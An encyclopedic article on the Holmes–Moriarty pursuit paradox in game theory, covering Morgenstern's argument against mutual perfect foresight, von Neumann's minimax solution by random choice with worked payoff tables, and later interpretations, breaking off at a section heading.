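# The Holmes–Moriarty pursuit paradox and the regress of mutual prediction

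## The train chase and Morgenstern's argument against perfect foresight (1893–1935)

The Holmes–Moriarty paradox is a puzzle in economics and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Two equally clever opponents each try to predict what the other will do and act on the prediction. But if one works out what the other expects him to do, he has a reason to do something else, which makes the expectation wrong. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern (1902–1977) raised the puzzle in a 1928 book and a 1935 article, using a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective flees by train from Professor Moriarty. He concluded that the two sides of such a contest cannot both have perfect foresight, and that economists who built perfect foresight into their theories of markets were assuming something impossible.

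Many people have since proposed ways out. The mathematician John von Neumann let the players choose at random. Later authors looked for predictions that stay true once everyone knows them, proved limits on what any predicting program can do, measured how many steps ahead people actually think, or lowered a player's score for thinking more. Computer scientists now meet the same difficulty in programs, including AI systems, that model one another. Each answer stops the endless chain of "he thinks that I think that he thinks" somewhere, but it may only move the chain to another place.

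### The flight from Victoria Station

The episode comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's 1893 story *The Final Problem*, in which Holmes faces an enemy who is his equal. Moriarty is a former professor of mathematics who directs much of London's crime without being suspected. Holmes has spent three months building a case against him and must stay alive until the police arrest the whole gang the following Monday. He and Dr Watson board the Continental express at Victoria Station. As it pulls out, Moriarty pushes through the crowd on the platform, too late to stop it.

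Watson thinks they have shaken off Moriarty, but Holmes expects him to hire a special train, because he considers Moriarty his intellectual equal and would do the same in his position. The express stops at Canterbury, and passengers always wait at least a quarter of an hour for the boat, so the special would catch them at the harbour. Holmes and Watson therefore get off at Canterbury, planning to go across country to Newhaven and take a different boat to Dieppe. They have barely hidden behind a pile of luggage when the special passes through the station without stopping.

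Holmes comments that there are limits to Moriarty's intelligence, and that it would have been a "coup-de-maitre", a masterstroke, had he deduced what Holmes would deduce and acted on it. The remark is odd because Holmes's whole plan assumed that Moriarty would do what Holmes would do. Holmes used that rule to predict the special train, but in Moriarty's place he would surely also have thought of Canterbury and been waiting on the platform. Doyle saw this further step and let Holmes win by having Moriarty fail to take it.

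Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had foreseen that Holmes would get off at the intermediate station. Moriarty would have stopped there too. If Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on the train, and if Moriarty had foreseen that in turn, he would also have gone to the end of the line, and so on without limit. Morgenstern simplified the story to make this problem clear. He named Dover as the destination, which Doyle never does, and left out the boat to Dieppe. He and von Neumann simplified it further when they retold it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Carter (1988) quotes their version in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, a short discussion paper on their treatment. In that version, Canterbury is the only intermediate stop, each man must choose his station without knowing the other's choice, and Holmes can expect with certainty to be killed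 if they meet on the same platform.

The original story differs from this tidier version in several ways. Watson suggests having Moriarty arrested on arrival, and Holmes refuses only because the smaller members of the gang would then escape. Holmes expects a "murderous attack" if they meet, but adds that two can play at that game, so his death is far from certain. The two men's interests are not exactly opposed, since Holmes tells Moriarty that he would gladly accept his own destruction if it assured Moriarty's, and the story ends with both apparently dead at the Reichenbach Falls. Getting off at Canterbury also works as an escape, since Holmes is in Brussels the same night. These differences don't change the puzzle, though some affect the numbers assigned to it.

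### The chase as a game

A game, in the technical sense, has players, a set of choices open to each player, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a given player. In the chase there are two players, and each chooses Dover or Canterbury without seeing what the other has chosen. A definite choice of this kind is a pure strategy. (The alternative, letting chance choose with fixed probabilities, is a mixed strategy.)

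Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty a payoff of 100 if both men choose the same station, since he then catches Holmes. He gets 0 if Holmes stops at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, because Holmes is alive but has not left the country. He gets −50 if Holmes reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury, because Holmes then escapes. Holmes's payoff is always the negative of Moriarty's, so the two add up to zero, and game theorists call such a game zero-sum.

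These standard payoffs for the chase are a modelling choice. A model closer to Doyle's story would give both escapes the same payoff, since Holmes gets away from Canterbury as completely as he could have from Dover.

A best reply is the choice that does best against a given choice of the opponent. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty's best reply is Dover, which brings him 100 where Canterbury would bring −50. If Moriarty goes to Dover, Holmes's best reply is Canterbury, where he loses nothing instead of 100. With two stations and two players there are four possible outcomes, and in every one of them somebody has made a mistake:

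| Moriarty | Holmes | Payoff to Moriarty | Payoff to Holmes | Who should have chosen differently, and what he would have gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dover | Dover | 100 | −100 | Holmes, by stopping at Canterbury: 100 |
| Dover | Canterbury | 0 | 0 | Moriarty, by stopping at Canterbury: 100 |
| Canterbury | Canterbury | 100 | −100 | Holmes, by going on to Dover: 150 |
| Canterbury | Dover | −50 | 50 | Moriarty, by going on to Dover: 150 |

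The rows follow the order of the reasoning. Moriarty heads for Dover, so Holmes stops at Canterbury. Moriarty foresees this and stops there too. Holmes foresees that and goes on to Dover, and Moriarty follows him, which returns them to the top row. No pair of definite choices is stable, because one man would always change his choice on learning the other's. The cycle appears whatever the exact numbers, as long as Moriarty prefers meeting Holmes to missing him, whichever station Holmes has picked, and Holmes prefers the reverse.

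Perfect foresight is coherent if only one of the two men has it. If Moriarty always knows where Holmes will get off and Holmes knows nothing of Moriarty's choice, Moriarty goes to the same station and gets 100. If only Holmes has foresight, he avoids Moriarty at either station, so Moriarty can do no better than go to Dover, where he gets 0 instead of the −50 he would get at Canterbury. Moriarty's payoff is therefore at least 100 points higher when he has the foresight than when Holmes does. If both men have it, the result is a contradiction, because Moriarty's payoff would have to be 100 and also no more than 0.

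This is the regress of mutual prediction, in which each player's prediction has to include the other's prediction of it, which has to include the first prediction, and so on. In 1928 Morgenstern drew a slightly comic conclusion: either the two men think so hard that they never act, or the one with the weaker mind gives himself up at Victoria, since the loser could be known before the start and the journey is unnecessary. Carter notes that the 1944 book still refers to this suggestion. But it only works if one man is weaker, so that his opponent can think one step past the point where he stops. That is one-sided foresight again, and if the two were truly equal, neither would have a reason to surrender.

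### From forecasts to prices

According to MacTutor's *Oskar Morgenstern*, a biography on the University of St Andrews' history-of-mathematics site, Morgenstern wrote his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") during a research fellowship at Harvard in 1926–27. The Harvard Economic Service was then selling forecasts based on three curves, for speculation, business and money. Morgenstern thought an economy was too complicated for such regularities. His deeper objection was that when many people believe a forecast, it changes the behaviour it was meant to predict.

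If a trusted institute announces that wheat will be cheap in October, farmers who believe it sell in August. Their sales lower the August price and leave little wheat for October, when it becomes expensive. The institute could allow for this reaction and publish a corrected figure, but the farmers would react to that too, and if they knew the institute's methods, they could allow for the correction before it appeared. Morgenstern used the chase to illustrate this regress.

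The comparison is inexact because Moriarty wants to defeat Holmes's prediction, while the farmers reacting to the institute's forecast only want a good price. A reaction can even make a forecast come true, as when depositors hear that a bank will fail and all withdraw their money. Morgenstern's 1928 claim was therefore too sweeping, since people's reactions to a forecast do not necessarily make it wrong. In the 1950s, economists took up the mathematical question of whether a forecaster can find a figure that will still be correct after people react to it.

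In 1935 Morgenstern used the same example to challenge economic theory itself, in an article whose title translates as "Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium". An economy is in equilibrium when everyone's plans fit together at current prices, so nobody has a reason to change their own. Equilibrium on a single market day doesn't require anyone to know much. But a baker deciding whether to buy an oven needs to know what bread will sell for next year, so economists who wanted a theory of equilibrium over time had to address what people expect.

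Some economists had written that people form correct expectations. John Hicks argued in 1933, in the Viennese journal that later printed Morgenstern's article, that equilibrium over time requires perfect foresight. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), described the members of a perfectly competitive market as practically all-knowing, and traced profit to the uncertainty that distinguishes real markets from this ideal. In 1928 Friedrich Hayek treated the same good at two dates as two goods with two prices, so that a person planning over time needs to know both prices. Morgenstern complained that nobody in this literature had asked exactly what people were supposed to foresee, or how far ahead.

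Morgenstern's answer began with prices. Market prices result from what buyers and sellers do, so a trader who foresees next year's prices with certainty must know what the others will do, or at least the combined effect of their actions. Their actions depend on their expectations, including expectations about him, because his purchases move the price a little and perfect foresight on their part would cover those purchases. He must therefore know how his own future acts and theirs affect each other. So even perfect foresight of prices alone would require everyone to know everything about everyone else.

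Morgenstern was dismissive of this picture. The economics blog Uneasy Money, in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), quotes his remark that such a theory contains no ordinary men, only "exactly equal demi-gods". Their equality creates the problem. One demi-god alone in a market would become very rich, but two would each have to predict the other's predictions, as Holmes and Moriarty do.

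Morgenstern wrote, in a passage that MacTutor quotes, that between such equals there is always "an endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions". He argued that knowledge cannot break this chain and that only an arbitrary decision to stop thinking and act can. He used this against the idea, held by Knight among others, that perfect foresight would remove risk from economic life, because even the demi-gods, who would know everything, would still be uncertain of one another.

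### The argument step by step

Morgenstern wrote as an economist and did not lay out premises. His reasoning about the chase can be put as a proof by contradiction:

1. Each man correctly foresees, before he acts, the station that the other will choose.
2. Each man makes a definite choice, Dover or Canterbury.
3. Each man makes the best reply to what he foresees.
4. Moriarty's best reply is always the station that Holmes chooses, and Holmes's best reply is always the station that Moriarty does not choose.
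5. Moriarty foresees Holmes's station and makes his best reply, so the two men choose the same station.
6. Holmes foresees Moriarty's station and makes his best reply, so they choose different stations.
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the first four lines cannot all be true.

Line 4 follows directly from the payoffs. Morgenstern assumed definite choices and best replies because economic theory did, so he rejected line 1.

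If Holmes tires of the chain, he might end it with an arbitrary resolution to get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty has perfect foresight, he foresees this decision like any other event, stops at Canterbury and collects 100. Holmes, who also has perfect foresight, would have foreseen that and would not have decided on Canterbury. So a resolution can end the chain only if the other man fails to foresee it, which would mean his foresight was not perfect. Morgenstern made this point himself, and it gives the argument its force because it rules out the most natural way to end the chain.

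The argument is logically valid for the chase, but it leaves open which line to give up, and later answers differ mainly on this. Von Neumann gave up definite choices. If each man chooses at random, each can know the other's probabilities without knowing where he will get off. Economists who looked for forecasts that stay accurate once published accepted that the best replies in the chase form a cycle, but denied that those in a market must do the same. Logicians and computer scientists agreed with Morgenstern in rejecting line 1 and gave his conclusion a stricter form for opponents that are programs. Experimenters also rejected line 1, but because real people stop after a step or two of prediction and are often wrong. If the effort of thinking counts, the meaning of "best" in line 3 changes, because one more step of prediction may not be worth the effort. Theories of learning keep the best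 replies and require only that the players' beliefs about each other become accurate over time.

The argument also assumes that the two men decide separately, so that Holmes can change his mind without changing Moriarty's forecast of him. The list leaves this out because nobody in 1935 would have thought to write it down. The assumption is obvious enough for two people on two trains, but less obvious when the opponents are programs and one predicts the other by running a copy of it.

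Morgenstern wrote that the endless chain of mutual prediction is always there, and concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium cannot be reconciled. Doyle's story contains a counterexample. On the evening before the flight, Holmes tells Watson to meet him in the second first-class carriage from the front. Each man predicts that the other will be there, knows that the other predicts the same of him, and so on without end, yet both predictions come true because both men want to meet. Mutual foresight breaks down in the chase because Moriarty wants to choose the same station as Holmes, Holmes wants to avoid him, and each has to commit to a single station. Markets contain both kinds of situation. Traders who want to sell just before everyone else does resemble Moriarty and Holmes, while a buyer and a seller who both want the deal are closer to Holmes and Watson.

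Hayek made a related point in 1937, in what looks like a reply. He argued that a theory of equilibrium doesn't need perfect foresight, in the sense of knowing everything, but only correct foresight, which means that people's expectations are right about the things on which their plans depend. He added that people don't need correct foresight before they can reach equilibrium, because saying that an economy is in equilibrium just means that their expectations are correct. This greatly weakens Morgenstern's attack on Hicks, since traders who each expect the price that in fact comes about need not have reasoned about one another. It doesn't resolve the chase, though. Holmes and Moriarty each need to predict only which station the other will choose, but whatever they expect, at least one of them will be wrong if each makes his best reply.

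### Levels of foresight

Morgenstern looked to logic for a way around the impossibility. According to MacTutor, when he looked back on his 1928 book, he named the philosopher and logician Bertrand Russell and the mathematician Hermann Weyl as strong influences on his scientific outlook. Russell had found a contradiction in the mathematics of his day. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. He resolved this with the theory of types, which sorts sets into levels and lets a set contain only things from lower levels. No set can then contain itself, so the question of whether this one does cannot arise.

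The chase leads to the same kind of contradiction as Russell's paradox. Let *m* be Moriarty's station and *h* be Holmes's. If both men have perfect foresight and choose their best replies, Moriarty's choice requires *m* = *h* and Holmes's requires *h* ≠ *m*. Together, these conditions imply that Holmes's station differs from itself. Morgenstern suggested that one might distinguish levels of foresight, as Russell had done with sets, but he offered this as an analogy and did not work it out.

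Applied to the chase, the scheme would work roughly as follows. Forecasts at the bottom level concern things that do not react, such as timetables and the speed of a special train. Forecasts at the next level may take account of people who make bottom-level forecasts, and in general a forecast may cover only forecasts from below its own level. If Moriarty reasons from the timetable alone, Holmes can predict him completely from the next level. They cannot both predict each other completely, since each would have to be on a higher level than the other. This removes the contradiction, but it also rules out complete foresight on both sides, which was the thing in question. The scheme also does not determine which man gets the higher level. If both may choose, each will want to be one level above the other, so the regress recurs in the choice of a level instead of the choice of a station.

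Morgenstern also distinguished between knowing a theory and foreseeing events. Economists had written as if people in the market must understand how it works in order to foresee what it will do. But economists are still trying to find out how the market works, and it is strange to begin a theory by assuming that everyone it describes already knows. Separating the two kinds of knowledge makes the assumption less extravagant. Both men on the trains can know the theory of the chase, including the payoffs and the circle of best replies, and each can know that the other knows it. This produces no contradiction, because the theory does not specify a station. The contradiction requires foresight of the event, in this case where a particular train will stop on a particular morning.

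In 1935, Morgenstern had no theory of the chase that each player would still have reason to follow when both knew it. A paper already contained one, but he had not read it.

The 1935 article led the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists around Moritz Schlick, to invite Morgenstern to speak. Karl Menger, a mathematician in the Circle, asked him to repeat the talk at Menger's own mathematical colloquium. According to MacTutor, the topologist Eduard Čech heard him there and told him that von Neumann had already dealt with similar questions in a paper on the theory of parlour games. That paper, "Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele", had appeared in 1928, the same year as *Wirtschaftsprognose*. Čech explained its main ideas and pressed Morgenstern to study it. Morgenstern meant to, but he was running the Austrian institute for business-cycle research, travelling constantly to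 Geneva, Paris and London, and watching the Nazi threat grow. In his spare time he read logic and set theory, tried to follow Kurt Gödel's work on undecidability with Menger's help, and took mathematics lessons from Abraham Wald, a statistician at his institute. He met von Neumann only after emigrating, at Princeton in February 1939.

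## Von Neumann's solution by random choice (1928–1944)

Von Neumann presented his theory of games to the mathematical seminar in Göttingen in December 1926, more than a year before it appeared in print. He began by asking how one of several players in a game must play to get the best result he can. Kjeldsen (2001) goes through the 1928 paper step by step in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. The 1928 paper's starting point is close to Morgenstern's. Every player's result depends on what all the players do, but each controls only his own part.

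Von Neumann defined games broadly enough to include both roulette and chess. Most games unfold in steps, and the players learn things along the way. To simplify them, he had each player choose a complete plan, which he called a strategy, with a decision for every situation that might arise. Because the plan already provides for whatever the player may learn, he can choose it before the game starts, without knowing his opponent's plan. In this form chess resembles the chase, except that each side has far more than two strategies. A very large class of contests can therefore be treated as two people choosing at the same moment, each without knowing the other's choice.

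In 1928 von Neumann could not prove that best strategies exist for three or more players. He could prove it for two-player zero-sum games.

### Showing one's hand

Von Neumann asked what payoff a player could still be sure of if his opponent, against the rules, knew his choice. If Moriarty has to reveal his station first, Holmes has one-sided foresight, and the best Moriarty can get is 0, by revealing Dover. This is the max-min, the largest of the smallest payoffs. If Holmes has to reveal his station instead, Moriarty gets 100, which is the min-max, the smallest of the largest payoffs.

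In the real chase neither man sees the other's choice, so Moriarty should do at least as well as he would if only he had to reveal his choice, and no better than he would if only Holmes had to. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built the argument of their 1944 book around these two imaginary games, which they called the minorant and the majorant game. They described the difference between the two, which is 100 points in the chase, as the advantage of finding out one's opponent over being "found out" by him.

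Some games have no such gap. If police guarded the platform at Canterbury, so that a meeting there brought Moriarty −60 instead of 100, he would go to Dover whatever Holmes did. Holmes would therefore get off at Canterbury, and either man could announce his plan without losing by it. The max-min and the min-max would both be 0, and Morgenstern's paradox would not arise. With the standard payoffs the two figures are 0 and 100, and as long as each man must name a definite station, the argument leaves open any value between them.

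### Letting chance choose

Von Neumann's solution lets a player choose probabilities instead of a strategy. The player puts numbered tickets into an urn in the proportions he wants, draws one, and plays the strategy with that number. Sakai (2021), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*, quotes the Japanese game theorist Mitsuo Suzuki's version for the chase, in which Moriarty makes a lottery of five tickets, three for Dover and two for Canterbury.

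Let *q* be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover and *p* the probability that Holmes does. The two draws are independent, so Moriarty's average payoff is

100*pq* + 0 × (1 − *p*)*q* − 50*p*(1 − *q*) + 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

A little algebra turns this into

40 + 250(*q* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.4).

The two imaginary games can be played again with an announced probability in place of a station. If Moriarty announces a *q* above 0.6, his bracket is positive, and Holmes makes the other one negative by getting off at Canterbury. If Moriarty announces a *q* below 0.6, Holmes goes to Dover. Either way, Moriarty averages less than 40. His bracket is zero only at *q* = 0.6, where he averages exactly 40 whatever Holmes does. Holmes can likewise hold him to 40 by announcing *p* = 0.4, and any other announcement lets Moriarty do better.

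| Announced probability of Dover | Moriarty's payoff if he announces and Holmes replies | Moriarty's payoff if Holmes announces and he replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | −20 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

The top and bottom rows show the definite choices. If each man has to announce one of these, Moriarty can secure at most 0 and Holmes must concede at least 100. The rows in between show random choices, which close this gap. The highest figure in the middle column and the lowest in the right-hand column are both 40, although they occur at different probabilities.

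The gap closes because the opponent now learns only the odds from an announcement, instead of the station itself. He knows the contents of the urn but must choose without seeing the ticket. He can still exploit lopsided odds, but the announcer can correct them.

The two figures are equal, not merely close, because Holmes can choose between Dover and Canterbury with probabilities that leave Moriarty no way to improve his expected payoff. Near *q* = 0.6, each extra percentage point of probability on Dover gains Moriarty 1.5 points if Holmes goes there and loses him 1 point if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. When Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4, the expected gain of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 equals the expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Holmes's mixture therefore holds Moriarty to exactly the amount he could guarantee for himself.

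In larger games there are more threats to combine. Von Neumann proved that the right combination always exists, and this is the minimax theorem. For every two-player zero-sum game in which each side has a finite number of strategies,

max over *q* of min over *p* of the average payoff = min over *p* of max over *q* of the average payoff,

where *q* and *p* now stand for whole lists of probabilities, one for each strategy. The common number is the value of the game. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, put the point about foresight into their summary of the theorem: one player can guarantee this amount as an average gain, and the other as a maximum average loss, even if each knows the other's strategy.

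Random play was already known in 1928. Mathematicians had worked out such a solution for a card game in the early eighteenth century, and the French mathematician Émile Borel published notes on such games between 1921 and 1927. In 1953 Borel's colleague Maurice Fréchet proposed him as the founder of game theory. Von Neumann objected, as Carter recounts, that Borel had been unable to prove the decisive theorem. The general theorem is not needed to solve the chase, because the algebra above does so. But Morgenstern's complaint concerned all contests between equals, and without a proof one could suspect that some larger game had no solution even with random play.

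Von Neumann's difficult proof showed that there is always a saddle point, a pair of mixtures at which neither side can improve its average payoff by changing its own probabilities. Kjeldsen finds no mention of fixed points in the paper, although some historians have described the proof as an application of fixed-point theorems. Von Neumann made that connection later, in a 1937 article on a growing economy, published at Karl Menger's request.

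### The chase solved

Morgenstern finally studied the 1928 paper at Princeton. Sakai relates that when Morgenstern raised it with von Neumann, he learned that von Neumann had done no work on games since. Morgenstern explained the chase to him and wrote a longer account of the theory. Von Neumann then suggested that they write it together. They planned a pamphlet of about a hundred pages, but it came out in September 1944 as a book of more than six hundred, with the Holmes story as a worked example.

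The circle of best replies depended only on how each man ranks the outcomes, but once the players choose at random, their average payoffs also depend on how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. This is why von Neumann and Morgenstern developed their theory of expected utility, in which the numbers record how a person ranks gambles as well as certainties. In this theory, the value of 40 means that Moriarty is exactly as well off at the start of the chase as with a lottery that gives him a 40 per cent chance of catching Holmes and a 60 per cent chance of Holmes being stuck alive in England.

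One can check each man's mixture by asking whether it leaves his opponent indifferent. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, Holmes's average payoff is:

- at Dover: 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 50 = −40
- at Canterbury: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−100) = −40

If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4, Moriarty's average payoff is:

- at Dover: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40
- at Canterbury: 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 100 = 40

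Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each outcome.

| Moriarty | Holmes | Probability | Payoff to Moriarty | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dover | Dover | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 100 | 24 |
| Canterbury | Canterbury | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 100 | 24 |
| Dover | Canterbury | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Canterbury | Dover | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | −50 | −8 |

The two men meet with probability 0.48. Holmes escapes abroad with probability 0.16, and with probability 0.36 he survives at Canterbury but is still in England. The payoffs, weighted by these probabilities, add up to 40.

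Holmes goes to Dover less often than not, even though it offers him the better escape, because Moriarty knows this and is more likely to go there. If a clean escape were worth 200 points to Holmes instead of 50, he would go to Dover only a quarter of the time, and Moriarty would go there three quarters of the time. Holmes would still gain from the higher prize, because his average loss would fall from 40 points to 25. In a version closer to Doyle, where both escapes are worth the same to Holmes, each man tosses a fair coin.

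Other modelling choices change the numbers too. Brown University's *Handout 4 for Zero Sum Games* measures payoffs by Holmes's chance of survival and adds a risky boat from Canterbury, which gets him to the Continent only half the time. Holmes then gets off at Canterbury with probability 2/3, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 2/3, and Holmes survives one time in three. The method is the same, and again Holmes's chance of survival doesn't depend on which man reveals his probabilities first.

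In the standard chase, Holmes's mixture gives him a 52 per cent chance of survival only if Moriarty also plays the solution. If Moriarty always waits at Canterbury while Holmes goes on to Dover with probability 0.4, Moriarty catches and kills him 60 per cent of the time. Holmes's average loss is still 40, because he escapes in the other 40 per cent of cases. The mixture guarantees that his average loss won't exceed 40, whatever Moriarty does.

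Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* blurs this distinction. It recommends the 0.4 mixture to Holmes because he survives with probability 0.52, compared with 0.5 if both men toss fair coins. But by its own figures, Holmes's average loss is 37.5 with the two coins, which is less than the 40 with the mixture. Holmes should avoid the coin because Moriarty, if he knew about it, would go to Dover every time and average 50.

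### "48% dead"

In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their solution with Doyle's ending. They wrote that Doyle had "excusably" disregarded mixed strategies. Given that limit, they thought his ending was the best possible, because Moriarty goes on to Dover and Holmes gets off at Canterbury, which is what each would most probably do under their solution. But they found it "somewhat misleading" that Holmes wins completely when the odds favour Moriarty, and added that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria.

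Carter finds this footnote extraordinary. Holmes has a 48 per cent chance of dying before the journey, but he then either lives or dies, and one escape doesn't contradict the odds. Carter concludes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had not yet fully absorbed their own theory. He is right that Doyle's ending is consistent with the odds, since it is the most likely of the four outcomes, at 36 per cent. But his conclusion about von Neumann and Morgenstern seems harsh, because the "48% dead" remark reads most naturally as a joke about a probability.

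The footnote has a different weakness. It replaces a probability of 60 per cent with certainty, which removes the unpredictability that protected Holmes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern test a choice by what a player can still secure when his opponent finds him out. By that test, Canterbury is no better for Holmes than Dover, since each exposes him to a loss of 100. Doyle's ending is the most probable one, but the chase has no solution in which each player makes a definite choice.

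The story also does not confirm the theory, because the solution gives each of the four possible endings a positive probability. Scientific American remarks that the two men "follow the laws of game theory" and wonders whether Doyle had good instincts, but the same remarks would have fit any ending. Testing the theory would require many chases, or evidence of how the two men chose.

### Why draw lots at all?

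The indifference that confirms the solution also leaves each man, given the other's odds, with no incentive to choose the exact odds it requires. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, Holmes averages −40 by going to Dover, by getting off at Canterbury, or by any mixture of the two. He has no reason to draw lots, let alone to prefer the mixture 0.4. Moriarty is in the same position. But if Holmes skips the draw and gets off at Canterbury, and Moriarty can foresee this, the regress of mutual prediction starts again. In a model where drawing lots takes even a little effort, each man would do better to choose without drawing.

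One reply, from von Neumann's own reasoning, is that the draw protects Holmes if he is wrong about Moriarty or if Moriarty discovers his plan. With the 0.4 mixture he can't average worse than −40 whatever Moriarty does, while either definite choice could lose him 100. This gives a cautious man a good reason to draw. Kjeldsen notes the common criticism that the solution is too defensive, since it is the best one can do in the worst possible case. The mixture does not take advantage of a foolish opponent. If Holmes were sure to get off at Canterbury, a Moriarty who kept to his 0.6 mixture would average 40, when he could have had 100 by waiting there.

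The argument for minimax play is also in tension with the theory of utility in the same book. Someone who maximises expected utility is supposed to choose what does best on average given his beliefs about what will happen, so a guarantee against cases he thinks unlikely has no special weight for him. Daniel Ellsberg criticised the argument as incomplete in 1956. Hart and colleagues (1994) describe a gap between von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and the presumption that someone who maximises expected utility would judge a zero-sum game by its value. They set out to close the gap by deriving utility and value together from one analysis of choice, thereby accepting that the original axioms did not suffice. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, went further and offered examples that in their view cast doubt on minimax play in games described move by move.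 Those examples don't apply directly to the chase, where each man moves once.

*Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, an Alignment Forum post whose writer was also dissatisfied with the 1944 argument, gives a different justification. If a player believes that her opponent will accurately predict whatever strategy she chooses and make the best reply, she is in effect announcing her strategy, so she should choose the one that does best when announced. Holmes is then no longer indifferent, because against Moriarty's best reply he loses an average of 40 with the 0.4 mixture, an average of 50 with a fair coin, and 100 with a definite station.

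The objection holds Moriarty's odds at 0.6 whatever Holmes decides, while the post's argument has them change with Holmes's decision. The objection looks more realistic when the two men are on separate trains, because Moriarty receives no sign that Holmes has changed his mind. But if Moriarty is so nearly Holmes's equal that he goes through the same reasoning, including the change of mind, his forecast will follow Holmes's decision. The case for drawing lots is therefore stronger the more literally one takes the premise that the two are equally intelligent.

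In 1973 the Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi gave a reply in which nobody draws lots. He pointed out that no one knows another person's payoffs exactly. Suppose that each man has a private whim about Dover, worth anything from −10 to +10 points to him, with all amounts equally likely. Each knows his own whim but only the range of the other's. Holmes should then go to Dover if his whim in its favour exceeds about 1.8 points, and Moriarty should go there unless his whim against it exceeds about 2.1. Each man has a definite best choice, except in the vanishingly rare case of an exact tie. But to someone who doesn't know the whims, Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.409 and Moriarty with probability 0.607. If the whims range only from −1 to +1, the probabilities become 0.401 and 0.601, and they approach 0.4 and 0.6 as the range shrinks towards zero.

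Harsanyi proved that this works for nearly all games. The result is called purification because it rebuilds a mixed strategy out of pure ones. It answers the objection well, since each man now has a positive reason for what he does. But Holmes's whim must stay secret, as the ticket drawn from the urn had to. Moriarty must know how Holmes's whims are distributed but not which one Holmes has this morning, because then he would know the station.

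Robert Aumann, an Israeli-American game theorist, argued in the 1980s that the probabilities describe each man's uncertainty about the other. On his view, 0.4 is how likely Moriarty thinks it is that Holmes will go to Dover, though Holmes may already have decided on Canterbury for reasons of his own. These beliefs must balance, but Holmes doesn't randomise, so there is no need to explain why he should.

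This reading is simple, but Holmes can't use it to decide where to get off. It also doesn't explain why Moriarty's belief should be 0.4. If Moriarty thought the probability was 0.41, he would strictly prefer Dover. If Holmes knew this, he would certainly get off at Canterbury, and Moriarty's belief would be badly wrong. So 0.4 is the only belief that can be correct when Holmes knows it, but that doesn't explain how Moriarty would come to hold it.

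Sakai rejects the lottery because he can't imagine a man like Holmes drawing lots in the middle of a duel, and because he thinks probabilities belong to games people play repeatedly, not to a single fight for life. He prefers Doyle's ending and appeals to what John Maynard Keynes called animal spirits, a spontaneous urge to act. But von Neumann's argument doesn't depend on repetition, since a single draw is enough to keep Moriarty from deducing which station Holmes will choose. An urge to act could protect Holmes in the same way, but if Moriarty can predict it, Holmes will be killed.

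### Knowing the odds and knowing the station

Von Neumann gave up Morgenstern's premise that each man makes a definite choice between Dover and Canterbury. Each man instead chooses at random, with set probabilities. This is still a best reply to the other man's strategy, but only in the weaker sense that no alternative does better on average. The men can still foresee each other's probabilities, though not each other's actual choices, and this knowledge gives neither a reason to change his own probabilities.

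Morgenstern had meant foresight of acts, however, and his claim about that still holds under the solution. If one man could foresee the ticket the other is about to draw, Moriarty's payoff would return from 40 to the old figures, 100 if he had the foresight and 0 if Holmes did. Foreseeing the other's station is therefore worth 60 points to Moriarty and 40 to Holmes, while knowing the odds is worth nothing to either. If both could foresee the tickets, the contradiction of 1935 would return unchanged. Random choice lets two equals share a theory of the chase only because it prevents each from foreseeing the other's act, which Morgenstern said they couldn't both do.

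Von Neumann did refute Morgenstern's further conclusion that the paradox remains however one twists it. Morgenstern had assumed that the opponent would foresee any arbitrary decision, but he hadn't considered a decision made by random draw. As he and von Neumann explained in 1944, the opponent can't find out what the player will do, because the player doesn't know himself.

Still, the endless chain of predictions doesn't lead to this solution. Suppose Moriarty first guesses that Holmes will toss a fair coin. His best reply is Dover, Holmes's best reply to that is Canterbury, Moriarty's reply is Canterbury, and the cycle repeats without ever coming near 0.6 and 0.4. They have to find those numbers by solving for the odds at which neither man would gain by changing his choice, and each has to expect that the other has solved for them too.

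## Equilibrium as a prediction that stays true when known (1950–2006)

Both men can know von Neumann's odds for the chase without wanting to change their plans, which is not true of any pair of definite choices. The odds are a fixed point, an input that a rule returns unchanged. Here the rule takes a prediction and returns what people do once they have heard it, so a fixed point is a prediction that is still true after everyone has reacted. In the 1950s, economists used this idea to answer Morgenstern's complaint about published forecasts, and the American mathematician John Nash used it to extend von Neumann's solution to games with any number of players.

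### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

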